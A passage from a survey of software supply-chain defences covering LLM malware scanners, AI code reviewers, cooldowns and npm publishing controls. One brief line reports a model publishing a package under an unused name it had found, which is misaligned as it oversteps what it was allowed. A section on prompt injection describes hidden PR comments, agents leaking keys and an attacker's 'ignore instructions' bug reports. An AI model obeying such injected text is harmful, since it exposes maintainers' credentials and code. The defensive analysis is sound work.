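| Only files with sensitive calls | 9.6% | 3.4% |
| Only the malicious logic, extracted by hand | 0% | 0.5% |

The last row is a best case, because a person had already found the attack and removed everything else. The researchers then built MalTotal to automate the removal. It skips projects without sensitive calls. In the rest, it works backwards from each sensitive call, as IntelGuard does, to collect the code that affects the call, including the functions that lead to it. It then merges overlapping pieces and asks the model whether each result is malicious.

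Having the language model read every file in 2,168 projects would have cost $86.25 in fees. Reading only the suspicious files would have cost $31.87, and reading MalTotal's extracts cost $5.19. Recall on Python packages was also higher with the extracts, at 96.9% compared with 91.2% when the model read whole suspicious files, and precision was about the same.

Removing too much of the surrounding code makes the model's reviews less accurate. In a test on 500 samples, the researchers kept only the lines directly connected to each sensitive call instead of the full surrounding functions. This more than halved the text, but recall fell from 93% to 84% and precision from 95% to 89%. The discarded lines included developers' comments and variable assignments, which the model apparently needed to work out what the code was for. Following the chain of functions too far back also made the results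 worse, because it brought in more harmless code.

These tests used whole projects, but a reviewer of a diff also has to be given more or less of the surrounding code. One that sees only the changed lines lacks context, as with the smallest extracts, and one that reads the entire project for every commit is expensive to run.

Zhao and colleagues also ran MalTotal on about 120,000 GitHub projects that an earlier study had identified as suspiciously popular, which cost $338 in model fees. MalTotal flagged 1,553 projects, and human reviewers confirmed 564 of them as malicious and previously unknown. They rejected 502 as false alarms, many of them legitimate tools for remote administration or system monitoring. They set aside the other 487 because their README files said they were for security testing, research or malware collection.

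Having people check these results costs far more than running the model did. If a person needs ten minutes for each flagged project, checking all 1,553 would take about 260 hours.

### Do misleading comments fool the models?

An attacker can write a comment in malicious code to claim that the code is safe. The results of two 2026 studies seem to conflict on whether this works.

In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short programs, each with one vulnerability, and had eight models review them with and without misleading comments. Five models were commercial, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and three were open. Without comments, the commercial models found 89–96% of the flaws and the open models found 53–72%. The misleading comments changed each model's detection rate by at most five percentage points, sometimes raising it, and none of the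 changes was statistically significant.

Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes a test of seven unnamed models on 100 real scripts that the company had blocked as malicious or abusive, mostly phishing pages and tools for disguising internet traffic. The models detected 67.3% of the original scripts. They detected 53.3% when misleading comments made up a tiny share of the file, which the company presents as a successful deception.

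Thornton's programs were typically 15–60 lines long and contained flaws, while Cloudflare's scripts were deliberately abusive and some were several megabytes. File size probably explains most of the apparent disagreement. A few comments can be a tiny share of a file only if the file is large, and the models did badly on large files even without added comments. The 53.3% figure therefore comes from a group with a disproportionate number of hard cases.

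Cloudflare's own breakdown by file size makes a fairer comparison possible:

| File size | Scripts | Detected with no added comments | With 1 comment | With 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

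Weighting each row by its number of scripts gives overall detection rates of 66.8% with no added comments, 65.1% with one and 66.9% with 20. On average, the comments made almost no difference, as Thornton also found. File size made a large difference, which Thornton's programs were too short to reveal. Some of the largest scripts did not fit into the models' input. In others, the input included the harmful lines, but the models failed to distinguish them from the harmless library code around them.

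One cheaper model in Cloudflare's test was more vulnerable than the average suggests. It detected 90% of the original scripts but only 67% after Cloudflare added 20 comments. Another cheap model's detection rate rose from 65% to 75%. A team that relies on a single model should therefore test that model, since neither study's average predicts how an individual model will behave.

Cloudflare recommends removing comments before the review, while Thornton advises against it because detection by DeepSeek's model fell from 93% to 89% without them. That drop is no larger than the changes Thornton elsewhere attributes to chance, and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better without comments. MalTotal's results suggest that removing comments can also remove useful context, but none of these results show a large effect either way.

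Thornton got the best results by running a static scanner first and asking the model to check what it had flagged. This raised detection to 96.9% and caught 27 of 57 earlier misses. However, the test favoured this method because Thornton had confirmed in advance that static scanners could find every flaw in it. In a real project, many of the scanner's warnings would be false alarms, and the scanner would miss some attacks.

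### Removing the author's description

The description of a change can bias a model towards approving it.

Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*, tested how well detection recovers without the pull request's description. Each of their pull requests undid an old security fix, which brought back a known vulnerability, and had a reassuring description. They ran Claude Code with the review settings of ten real projects, mostly using Claude 4.5 models, and tested GitHub Copilot with its GPT-4 option.

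Claude Code approved 16 of 17 such changes. When the researchers removed the description, it rejected 11 of those 16. For the other five, they also told the model to ignore the commit message, and it rejected four, bringing the total rejected to 16 of 17. The remaining vulnerability affected only unusual configurations.

For 12 of 34 changes, Copilot either approved the change or gave an unclear answer. When the researchers left the description in place but told Copilot to ignore it, Copilot rejected all 12.

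These recoveries may overstate how well the method works. The researchers repeated the review only for changes that had got through, and because a model's answers can vary between runs, simply repeating the original review might have caught some of them. They also did not test the method on harmless pull requests. In another of their experiments, four older models classified between 68% and 97% of already repaired files as vulnerable, even under neutral instructions. A model that flags almost everything will reject an attack once reassuring claims no longer influence it, but it will also reject harmless changes.

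Shahriar and colleagues measured that side effect by giving eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same code with different information about its author, different instructions or a different verdict from an earlier scan. All eight models changed some of their answers. For example, every model found more vulnerabilities when asked to look for violations of security guidelines than when asked to confirm that the code followed them. Human reviewers also found far more vulnerabilities when told to look for security problems.

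The models' false alarms, however, rose about as fast as their correct detections. In the tests that varied the author, half of the C and C++ samples were vulnerable, and precision stayed between 49% and 55%, close to the 50% expected from flagging samples at random. The added information changed how often the models raised an alarm but did not make them better at telling vulnerable code from safe code.

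Shahriar and colleagues also found that telling a model to ignore such information did not protect it, although it did in the Copilot test. Removing the information is safer, because text the model never receives cannot affect its review. However, the model can then no longer detect when a change described as a spelling correction also alters the login code.

A project could keep both benefits by reviewing each change twice, once without the description and once with it, and looking closer if either review raises an alarm. Thornton tried the equivalent with comments and caught 20 of the 57 earlier misses. Reviewing twice doubles the model's cost and gives a harmless change two chances to set off a false alarm.

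## AI-written code and automated reviewers in daily use

By 2025 Datadog was reviewing its own code with BewAIre, a language-model tool that labels each change malicious or benign. In *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues report that it handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week. Their account and two later ones from Datadog describe its daily use in unusual detail.

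### How Datadog's reviewer works

The model receives the diff and details such as the author's name and the type of repository. It did badly on very large diffs, so the tool splits these into pieces, between files where possible, and the model classifies each piece. If the model flags any piece as malicious, the tool treats the whole change as malicious. An attack spread over several files might still look harmless in every piece.

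Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, in *From single pull requests to full software packages*, describe a newer version with two stages. A cheap model screens every change and clears most of them. A stronger model investigates the rest as an agent that can open other files, look up the author's history and check new dependencies against a public database. It can also look for reverted commits, which would not appear in the final diff. If it confirms the suspicion, Datadog's security staff receive an alert and decide whether the attack is real.

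The cheap model used to classify web addresses that imitate Datadog's as genuine. Datadog solved this with an ordinary program that compares each address with a list of likely imitations and gives the result to the model.

### What the error rates show

The first prototype flagged over 10% of harmless changes, which at the current volume would mean about 1,000 false alarms a week. Six months of work brought the rate below 0.03%, or about three a week. Some of the improvement came from telling the model to ignore patterns that had caused false alarms, such as demo environments. An attacker who learned of these exceptions could try to write an attack that fits one.

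Lamb and colleagues report a balanced accuracy above 93.5% but do not give the tool's recall. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless changes that the tool passes. The tool raised almost no false alarms, so these figures imply a recall of at least 87%. Ordinary accuracy was higher, at over 99.3%, because most of the test changes were harmless.

On a test set of 690 changes, the second stage raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.86% and cut false alarms from 17 to zero. The tool made 18 errors without the second stage and one with it, so it missed one malicious change in both cases. The second stage checks only flagged changes, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch an attack that the first stage has cleared. A test of this size could also produce zero false alarms if the true rate were about 0.4%, or 40 a week.

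Datadog chose these test changes itself, and it has a commercial interest in the results because it offers the tool to customers (Datadog, *Malicious PR protection*). It also used its collection of examples to improve the tool, and neither account mentions a separate set kept back for a final test. Some of the examples are famous attacks, which a recent model's training data may describe.

The false-alarm rate is more believable than the recall. During a trial of several months, Datadog's security staff checked every alert, so they could count the false ones. Nobody checked the thousands of changes a week that the tool passed, so any malicious ones it missed would not have been counted. The accounts do show that a company can run such a reviewer at this volume without overwhelming its staff.

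### The attack of February 2026

*When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) describes Datadog's best-documented catch, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw that claimed to be an AI agent. Within four days it opened 16 pull requests and targeted nine repositories, two of them Datadog's. StepSecurity also reported the attacker, which gives the catch some outside confirmation.

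On 27 February, at 5:26:25 UTC, the account opened a pull request containing a file whose name included a hidden command. One of Datadog's automated jobs copied the names of changed files into a script, and at 5:26:42 the script ran the command, which failed. BewAIre's alert arrived at 5:26:58, only 33 seconds after the pull request opened but 16 seconds after the command had run.

Despite the alert, the attacker tried again 18 minutes later. This time the command worked for the attacker, who added a harmless commit on a new branch. The job's credentials would have allowed more damage if Datadog had not already restricted them. Datadog's rules kept the attacker from changing the main branch or the version tags, automated jobs could not approve pull requests, and no critical secrets were accessible.

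The attack was also easy to recognise, because the account was seven days old and an encoded command in a file name has no innocent explanation. Catching it is therefore weak evidence of how BewAIre would do against a patient insider like Jia Tan.

### Twice as many pull requests

AI tools also increase the amount of code that needs review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer. By April 2026 the average active developer opened 44 pull requests a month, up from 21, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

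The company's total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The table applies the reported percentages to a company that started with 100 pull requests.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19 | 260 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
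| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more changes than before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. Reviewers approved many of the others without comment. The median reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month while their silent approvals roughly doubled, so much of the extra work probably got a quick look, though a silent approval can follow a careful reading.

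AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They did not go through more rounds of revision, so He and colleagues attribute the delay to a shortage of reviewers' time. Among changes that a person commented on, the slowest tenth had taken at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026.

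The share of pull requests that undo earlier ones fell slightly, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. They caution that this measure misses many defects. It is even less informative about planted code, because developers undo changes when they notice problems, and attackers try not to cause noticeable ones. Attacks are also too rare to change the share noticeably. If 20 of the study's 196,212 pull requests had been malicious, and the company had found and undone them all, the share would have risen by only 0.01 percentage points.

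This was one company with generous AI budgets, and its developers chose when to start using the tools, so other companies may see smaller increases. But if a company's code output grows faster than its reviewing staff, its reviewers have to read less of each change or leave more changes to automated tools.

### When one model checks another's work

A model that reviews code written by a similar model may miss the same errors the first model missed. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that two models from one family learned from much the same data. Without a separate description of what the code should do, the reviewer can only check the code against itself. In the worst case, the two models together miss as many errors as one model alone.

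Models can also be lenient towards their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models judged code more favourably in the conversation in which they had written it than in a new one. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. A project can therefore avoid most of this bias by starting each review in a new conversation.

A model that reviews its own work in a new conversation still has the same blind spots, though. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude in new conversations together found 43% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 57%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so part of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. On the code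 samples alone, GPT-5.4 found slightly more errors than Claude but raised more false alarms. Song used only 30 documents, all in Korean, and a program decided which errors counted as found, with no check by hand.

Using a different model to review code can do harm if that model is weaker. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A reviewing model then corrected each solution without being able to run it.

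| Author | Working solutions before review | After review by Claude | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed its own programs, it repaired three and broke three others. GPT-5.5 repaired three of Claude's programs and broke 13. A reviewer that only reports problems cannot break a program, but the same misjudgements would cause false alarms.

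Even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to 224 problems from 12 models and combined them in groups of five by majority vote. Voting raised reliability from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all five programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the expected gain.

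A project could try to choose models that make different mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the wording of 38 models' answers by measuring how well a compression program could shrink two answers together. Models whose answers had less structure in common also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen for having less structure in common gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

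These experiments concern honest mistakes. As with any scanner, an attacker who can run the project's model privately can revise a malicious change until it passes. A second model helps against this only if the attacker can't test against it too, or if it flags something the attack needs.

### Instructions hidden in the reviewed text

A language model reads instructions and data as one stream of text, so an AI reviewer may follow a command that an attacker has written into the change under review, an attack called prompt injection. AI reviewers commonly read a pull request's title, description and comments as well as its diff (Microsoft, 2026), and an outsider can write all of these. GitHub also lets authors include comments that are hidden on the displayed page but that an agent still reads (*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents*, 2026).

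The danger is greatest when the reviewer holds passwords or keys. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that the researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University got three popular agents, including Anthropic's security reviewer, to reveal keys and access tokens. The agents read malicious text in titles or comments and posted the credentials on GitHub, so the attacker did not need a server to collect them.

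Hackerbot-claw tried prompt injection on Datadog as well. Two hours after its first pull request, it filed two bug reports with text meant to make an AI agent ignore its instructions, label every open report and change the file that lists who must review which code. The agent, which ran on Claude, detected the attack and continued sorting reports.

Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of at least one success against Claude Opus 4.6. The chance was 40.7% against the older Sonnet 4.5, and 58.4% against the small Haiku 4.5 after only ten attempts. A maintainer would probably notice 100 suspicious pull requests to one project, but an attacker could instead send one to each of 100 projects.

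Hamsen and colleagues advise giving the model only the tools it needs and running it where it has no access to secrets. Their example is an agent that sorts pull requests into three categories. It can read one file and write its answer to another. A separate step then checks that the answer is one of the three permitted words. Only the final step, which applies the label, has the credential to do so. If an attacker takes control of the model, the worst result is a wrong label.

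A model used as an automated security reviewer can label a malicious change as safe even if it has no access to secrets or tools, and that wrong answer may be all the attacker wants. If the project merges whatever the model approves, an attacker who fools the model has in effect gained permission to merge. A project can limit this risk by letting the model flag problems but not replace a required human approval.

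### Packages that models invent

Coding agents also choose dependencies, and they sometimes suggest packages that do not exist. An attacker can register the invented name and wait for someone to install it, a method known as slopsquatting. Claude Mythos 5 exploited a similar gap when it published a package under an unused name it had found in setup instructions.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave about 40,000 programming requests to each of five models and checked the packages they named against npm and PyPI. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the mentions were of packages that did not exist. A 2024 study found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, so the main improvement has been in open models. Churilov did not test agents that can look up packages, which may do better.

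All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' models. Attackers can't register some of these names because the registries reserve or forbid them. Within six months, someone had registered 25 (about 1%) of all 2,282 invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which registries had previously found and removed malware.

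Rates may be higher for models that developers run on their own computers. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) studied such models and used a classifier that flagged 179 of 823 suggested package names. Half of those, about 11% of the total, were missing from PyPI. The other half existed but had suspicious descriptions or other details.

Checking whether a package exists gives little protection against slopsquatting, because the check passes if an attacker has registered the name, and the installation would fail anyway if nobody had. A useful check has to establish whether the package is the one the developer meant, for instance by looking at its age, its users and its link to a known project. A simpler rule is to let agents install only packages that the project already uses, and to have a person approve any new one.

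### What automated review is good for

Despite these problems, an automated reviewer can read every change, which no team of people can do at this volume. It does not tire, and it gets the same instructions for each change. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI tools reviewed 84% of pull requests, while people reviewed 68%.

Automated review is also cheap. Doutre and colleagues estimate that scanning a median-sized package costs 2.5 cents, assuming one in 20 needs the second stage. At that price, scanning 10,000 pull requests a week would cost $250. A person who spent one minute on each would need 167 hours. The estimate excludes months of development and the time staff spend on alerts, but the difference is large enough to justify automated review even if it catches only some attacks.

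The speed of detection also matters. When an attacker released a malicious version of the npm package node-ipc in May 2026, Datadog's tool detected it within five minutes, and the company told its customers less than 50 minutes later. The tool detected 95.5% of the confirmed malicious packages in Datadog's own collection.

### Which decisions remain for people

Datadog describes its reviewer as a guide to where people's judgment matters most. Investigating an alert requires such judgment. In February, Datadog's staff had to work out how the command had run, what it could have reached and how to repair the faulty job. If an alert concerns a colleague's account, someone has to ask that colleague whether they made the change.

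People also have to decide which changes may go in without a human reader. He and colleagues recommend settling this in advance and keeping track of the code that people no longer review. Otherwise, overloaded reviewers make the decision by default when they approve whatever the tool has passed. Risk scores can help sort the changes, but someone has to set the threshold and choose the files that always need human approval. Those files should include the automated reviewer's instructions, exceptions and permissions, since an attacker who can change them can switch the reviewer off.

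Someone responsible for the software has to decide whether to accept the behaviour a change introduces. A model can detect that a pull request would upload users' documents to a new server, but the maintainers have to decide whether that is a backup feature they want.

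## How layers combine and what raises an attacker's cost

No scanner or reviewer catches every attack, so most projects use several. Two scanners together catch more than either alone, but how much more depends on whether they miss the same packages.

### Two scanners on the same packages

On the npm benchmark, GuardDog missed 10.1% of the malware and IntelGuard missed 6.2%. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 0.6% (6.2% of 10.1%), or about 40 of the 6,420 malicious packages. Guo and colleagues found that 2.6%, or about 166 packages, got past both tools. Some attacks are hard for both to detect, such as packages that tamper with web pages. GuardDog catches few of these, and IntelGuard catches only 62.5% of them, compared with 98.5% of packages that send data out.

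A project with two scanners can act when either one flags a package or only when both do. The last three columns of the table apply the measured error rates to the example day at npm, with 30,000 packages, 300 of them malicious.

| Rule | Recall | Precision on the benchmark | Correct alarms in a day | False alarms in a day | Precision that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardDog alone | 89.9% | 97.0% | 270 | 730 | 27% |
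| IntelGuard alone | 93.8% | 98.2% | 281 | 440 | 39% |
| Either flags it | 97.4% | 96.0% | 292 | 1,051 | 22% |
| Both flag it | 86.3% | 99.5% | 259 | 118 | 69% |

Compared with IntelGuard alone, the "either" rule finds 11 more malicious packages but raises 611 more false alarms. The "both" rule misses 22 more malicious packages but raises 322 fewer false alarms. A registry that blocks packages automatically would probably prefer the "both" rule. A company that checks 20 new packages a week could easily handle the false alarms from the "either" rule, since there would be less than one a week.

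The false alarms overlap as well. About 29 harmless packages in the benchmark set off both tools, when independence would predict about three.

Adding a second scanner can also make results worse. Packj's static mode catches 665 malicious packages that GuardDog misses, but under the "either" rule it adds 6,015 false alarms and cuts precision from 97% to 50%. Combining two versions of SAP gains almost nothing because both use the same 140 features and so miss nearly the same packages. Guo and colleagues conclude that a useful second scanner, whatever its type, catches different malware without adding many false alarms.

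They also suggest saving money by running GuardDog on every package and sending only those it flags to a language model. As with the "both" rule, a package is reported only if both tools flag it. The model never checks the packages GuardDog clears, so recall falls to 86% if the model is IntelGuard.

### Fifty tries at a 97% scanner

Recall describes one attempt, and attackers can make many. If a scanner catches 97% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 50 gets through is

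```
1 − 0.97⁵⁰ = 0.78
```

or 78%. To keep that chance below 10%, the scanner would need a recall of about 99.8%.

Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. Suppose 3% of attackers have a method the scanner can't detect, and the other 97% keep submitting variations of code it always catches. Its recall on a first attempt is still 97%, but after 50 attempts only 3% of attackers have succeeded. But an attacker who learns from each rejection has a better chance with each new attempt and may need only a few.

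Defenders can also learn from each malicious package they catch. A registry can close the publisher's account, block the file's hash and search for other packages that contact the same server. Each failed attempt then makes the next one harder, unless the attacker can practise in private on a copy of the scanner. A registry that keeps its scanner secret and penalises failed attempts therefore gets more protection from the same recall.

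### A simple model of the attacker's costs

An attacker who wants money has to earn more than the attack costs. A rough formula for the expected profit is

```
profit = s × v × h × g − (n × c + k × b + d × w)
```

The first part is the expected gain, where s is the chance that at least one attempt gets through, v is the number of installs per hour that run the malicious code, h is the number of hours the code stays available, and g is the average gain per install. The second part is the cost of n attempts at c each, k accounts at b each, and d days of preparation or waiting at w per day.

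This example uses invented numbers to show which changes matter. An attacker buys a stolen maintainer account for $4,000, prepares ten variants at $20 each and spends eight days at $100 a day, for a total of $5,000. The attack has a 50% chance of getting through. If it does, it reaches 1,000 installs an hour for three hours and earns an average of $10 from each. The expected gain is $15,000 and the expected profit is $10,000.

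| Change | Expected gain | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Each variant costs ten times as much | $15,000 | $6,800 | $8,200 |
| A better scanner halves the chance of success | $7,500 | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| The registry removes the package after one hour | $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Four in five installs wait longer than three hours | $3,000 | $5,000 | −$2,000 |
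| An account costs four times as much | $15,000 | $17,000 | −$2,000 |

Making variants harder to produce hardly helps here, because they were already easy to produce. Attackers can also gain reputation easily. Tenable's *Download pumping* describes attackers who generated around 50,000 automated downloads by uploading 724 versions of one package. A rule that trusts packages with many downloads would have done little to hinder them.

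A worm brings the account term, b, close to zero after the first account, because the tokens it steals from each victim give it more accounts to publish from. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* reports that attackers keep some stolen tokens for a new campaign weeks or months later.

The model fits attackers who want a small gain from each of many victims. An attacker targeting one company may need only a single install, so cutting installs by 80% may not deter them. Jia Tan spent more than two years preparing, which makes sense only if the expected gain was enormous or the attacker did not care about the effort.

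The defences below mostly work on terms other than s. They don't require anyone to recognise malicious code.

### Cooldowns

A cooldown is a waiting period before a project installs a newly published version. An attacker can still publish a malicious version, but fewer projects install it while it is available. According to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026), Dependabot has waited three days before proposing a new version since July, unless the update fixes a known vulnerability.

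Automatic updates made the problem worse. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* found that Dependabot put the malicious axios version into a public repository five minutes after its upload. At least 895 public repositories moved to a malicious version before the attack ended.

Several people have counted how many past attacks a cooldown would have stopped. William Woodruff, whose November 2025 blog post made the idea popular, examined ten attacks. *On dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025) quotes Woodruff's results to dispute them. *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* (daniakash) reviews 21 incidents, and AWS's *Secure your npm and pip package updates in Amazon Linux* lists five.

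| Count | Attacks | Waiting period | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodruff | 10 | 7 days | 8 |
| Woodruff | 10 | 14 days | 9 |
| daniakash | 21 | 7 days | 11, and 2 more in part |
| AWS | 5 | 1 day | 5 |

The three lists overlap, so they are not independent confirmations. Daniakash's total also understates how well cooldowns work, because five of the 21 incidents, such as the SolarWinds break-in, did not involve a malicious package in a registry. Without those five, the count is 11 of 16.

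But at least one of those 11 looks wrong. The tj-actions attacker moved existing version tags to new code, so there was no new version to wait for. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package managers need to cool down*, points out a related gap: Dependabot judges the age of components like tj-actions by commit date rather than release date, so code committed 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day check.

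A bigger problem is that all three lists consist of famous attacks, mostly on popular packages, where somebody notices quickly. In older and broader collections, malware stayed available for much longer. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) found that malicious packages had been available for a median of 67 days, and an average of 209, before anyone reported them publicly. In *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020), a fifth of the newly found malware had been available for over 400 days. Detection has improved since, but MALFEX lasted three years. So a cooldown probably stops most hijacks of popular packages but few attacks through obscure ones.

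Tassio (2026) tried to choose the waiting period from data, using detection times in GitHub's Advisory Database weighted by how often people download each package, and recommended eight days. GitHub's three-day period and AWS's one-day period are based on shorter lists of incidents.

#### What waiting costs

Waiting before installing new versions also delays fixes. Most tools exempt security fixes from the wait, but they can recognise one only after somebody publishes an advisory. *Open or Sneaky?* (2021) found that 73.5% of npm advisories came out after the fix, with a median delay of 24 days among those. Until the advisory is published, the tools delay the fix like any other new version.

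A three-day cooldown is short compared with how long most projects take to update anyway. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) looked at Java projects that depended on packages with security releases. Projects that had set up Dependabot's routine version updates adopted the release after a median of 10.4 days, compared with 110.6 days for projects with no sign of Dependabot. The projects using Dependabot may simply be better maintained, but a project that starts using automatic updates with a cooldown will probably still get fixes much sooner than one that updates by hand.

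As insanitybit notes, an attacker could exploit the exemption by publishing a malicious version and then reporting a vulnerability in the previous one, so that tools treat the malicious version as an urgent fix. A reader of Brockmeier (2026), *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*, replied that a vulnerability report draws attention, which an attacker wants to avoid. The trick would probably work but also lead somebody to look at the code sooner.

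Cooldowns are easy to bypass by accident. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, gives the example of a developer who sets one up in a project and then installs a package by hand outside that project. Cooldowns are also easy to misconfigure. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, found a repository that had written `default` where Dependabot expected `default-days`, so its four-day cooldown had no effect. Only 135 of the 1,462 popular repositories they studied had tried the feature by the end of April 2026, which is a good reason to turn it on by default.

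#### If everyone waits

Paterson's main objection to cooldowns is moral as well as practical. Paterson argues that they work because people without one install the malicious version first and get hacked, which alerts everyone else. If everyone waited seven days, the attack would begin on the eighth.

Woodruff replied that the people who wait mostly rely on security companies, which scan new packages and profit from finding malware first. Some evidence supports this. Heffner reports in *Patch fast let it bake* that Socket flagged the malicious axios version about six minutes after publication, although the version stayed available for around three hours. No ordinary user is known to have run the Mythos 5 package before PyPI quarantined it.

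The disagreement is about how many attacks can be detected before they harm anyone. Suppose scanners find 80 of 100 attacks within three days by reading the code, and the other 20 are discovered only when they do harm. If everyone waits three days before installing new code, the 80 harm nobody and the 20 do the same damage three days later. That would be a large improvement, but waiting would achieve little if scanners found only 20 of the 100. Nobody seems to have measured the split, and recent attacks are mixed evidence, though XZ Utils and tj-actions were both discovered through their effects.

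Attackers would also adapt. Insanitybit argued in 2025 that past attacks cannot show how well cooldowns would work once attackers expect them. For example, malicious code could stay inactive until the waiting period ends. Anyone watching for strange behaviour would not notice it, but a scanner could still read the code, which would be public the whole time. By 2026 a commenter with the same name was defending cooldowns, arguing in InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* that a delay gives scanners more time and, unlike a scanner, needs no new rules when attackers change their code.

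Paterson would rather have the registry hold every new version for a few days before releasing it, as the Linux distribution Debian does before a package reaches its testing edition. Such an upload queue would protect people who have never heard of cooldowns and give maintainers time to notice a release they didn't make. Woodruff agreed that this would be better but thought it hard to impose on programmers who are used to publishing instantly. Urgent fixes would need a way to bypass the queue, and somebody would have to decide which fixes are urgent.

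### Install scripts off by default

Since version 12, released in July 2026, npm runs a dependency's install scripts only if the project has approved them. Without that approval, installing a package does not trigger malware that relies on an install script, as 72% of the malware in the npm benchmark does. The worm that npm failed to recognise in September also starts through an install script, so it would not have run for anyone using version 12 with its default settings.

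Socket says that almost every worm and credential stealer on npm since late 2025 ran during installation. This is also good evidence, though Socket sells protection against such attacks.

GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) explains that a dependency fetched from a Git repository could run code during installation even with scripts disabled. Version 12 therefore also refuses dependencies from Git and from arbitrary web addresses unless the user allows them.

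Blocking install scripts creates extra work for projects whose dependencies legitimately need them. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) warns that the block also covers packages that compile part of their code on the user's machine, even if they declare no script. Developers have to find out which packages need approval and record those approvals in the project's settings. Some will approve everything to get a broken build working again, and those projects will be no safer than before.

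This defence does not stop malicious code that runs when a program uses the package. In September 2025, attackers added code to chalk, debug and other packages to replace cryptocurrency wallet addresses inside web applications. The code needed no install script because the applications ran it. If many developers adopt npm 12, more attackers will presumably do the same.

Attackers may be able to steal fewer credentials if their code runs only when the application runs, and not when the package is installed. Developers often install a package on their own computers so that their editor can offer suggestions, but run the application somewhere else. The University of Cambridge's *Use package managers securely* says that its team runs applications in containers, which are isolated environments with few credentials, while a developer's computer may hold many more.

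### Human approval and short-lived credentials

Many attacks use a stolen publishing token, a long-lived credential that lets an automated job release packages. Trusted publishing removes this token. The build service proves its identity to the registry for each release and receives a credential that soon expires, so malware has no lasting token to steal. GitHub (2026) calls removing long-lived credentials the most effective step a project can take.

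Trusted publishing does not stop an attacker who controls the build job, because the registry accepts whatever the job sends. ChainDrop's attackers released infected versions of keyv this way. Trusted publishing also has a drawback for small projects. Robert, a technical blogger, notes that it works only with large build platforms, which makes the ecosystem's security depend on a few companies.

Staged publishing guards against an attacker who controls the build job. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* explains that the job uploads the finished package to a queue, where nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with a second factor, such as a code from a phone or a physical security key. A project can restrict its build job to adding packages to the queue, so that the job cannot publish directly.

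An attacker now needs both control of the build job and the maintainer's second factor. This requirement would probably have kept the infected keyv versions off npm, unless the attackers had also captured the maintainer's npm login. But the two obstacles, like the two scanners, may not be independent, because malware on a maintainer's laptop could change the code and then wait for the maintainer to approve the release as usual.

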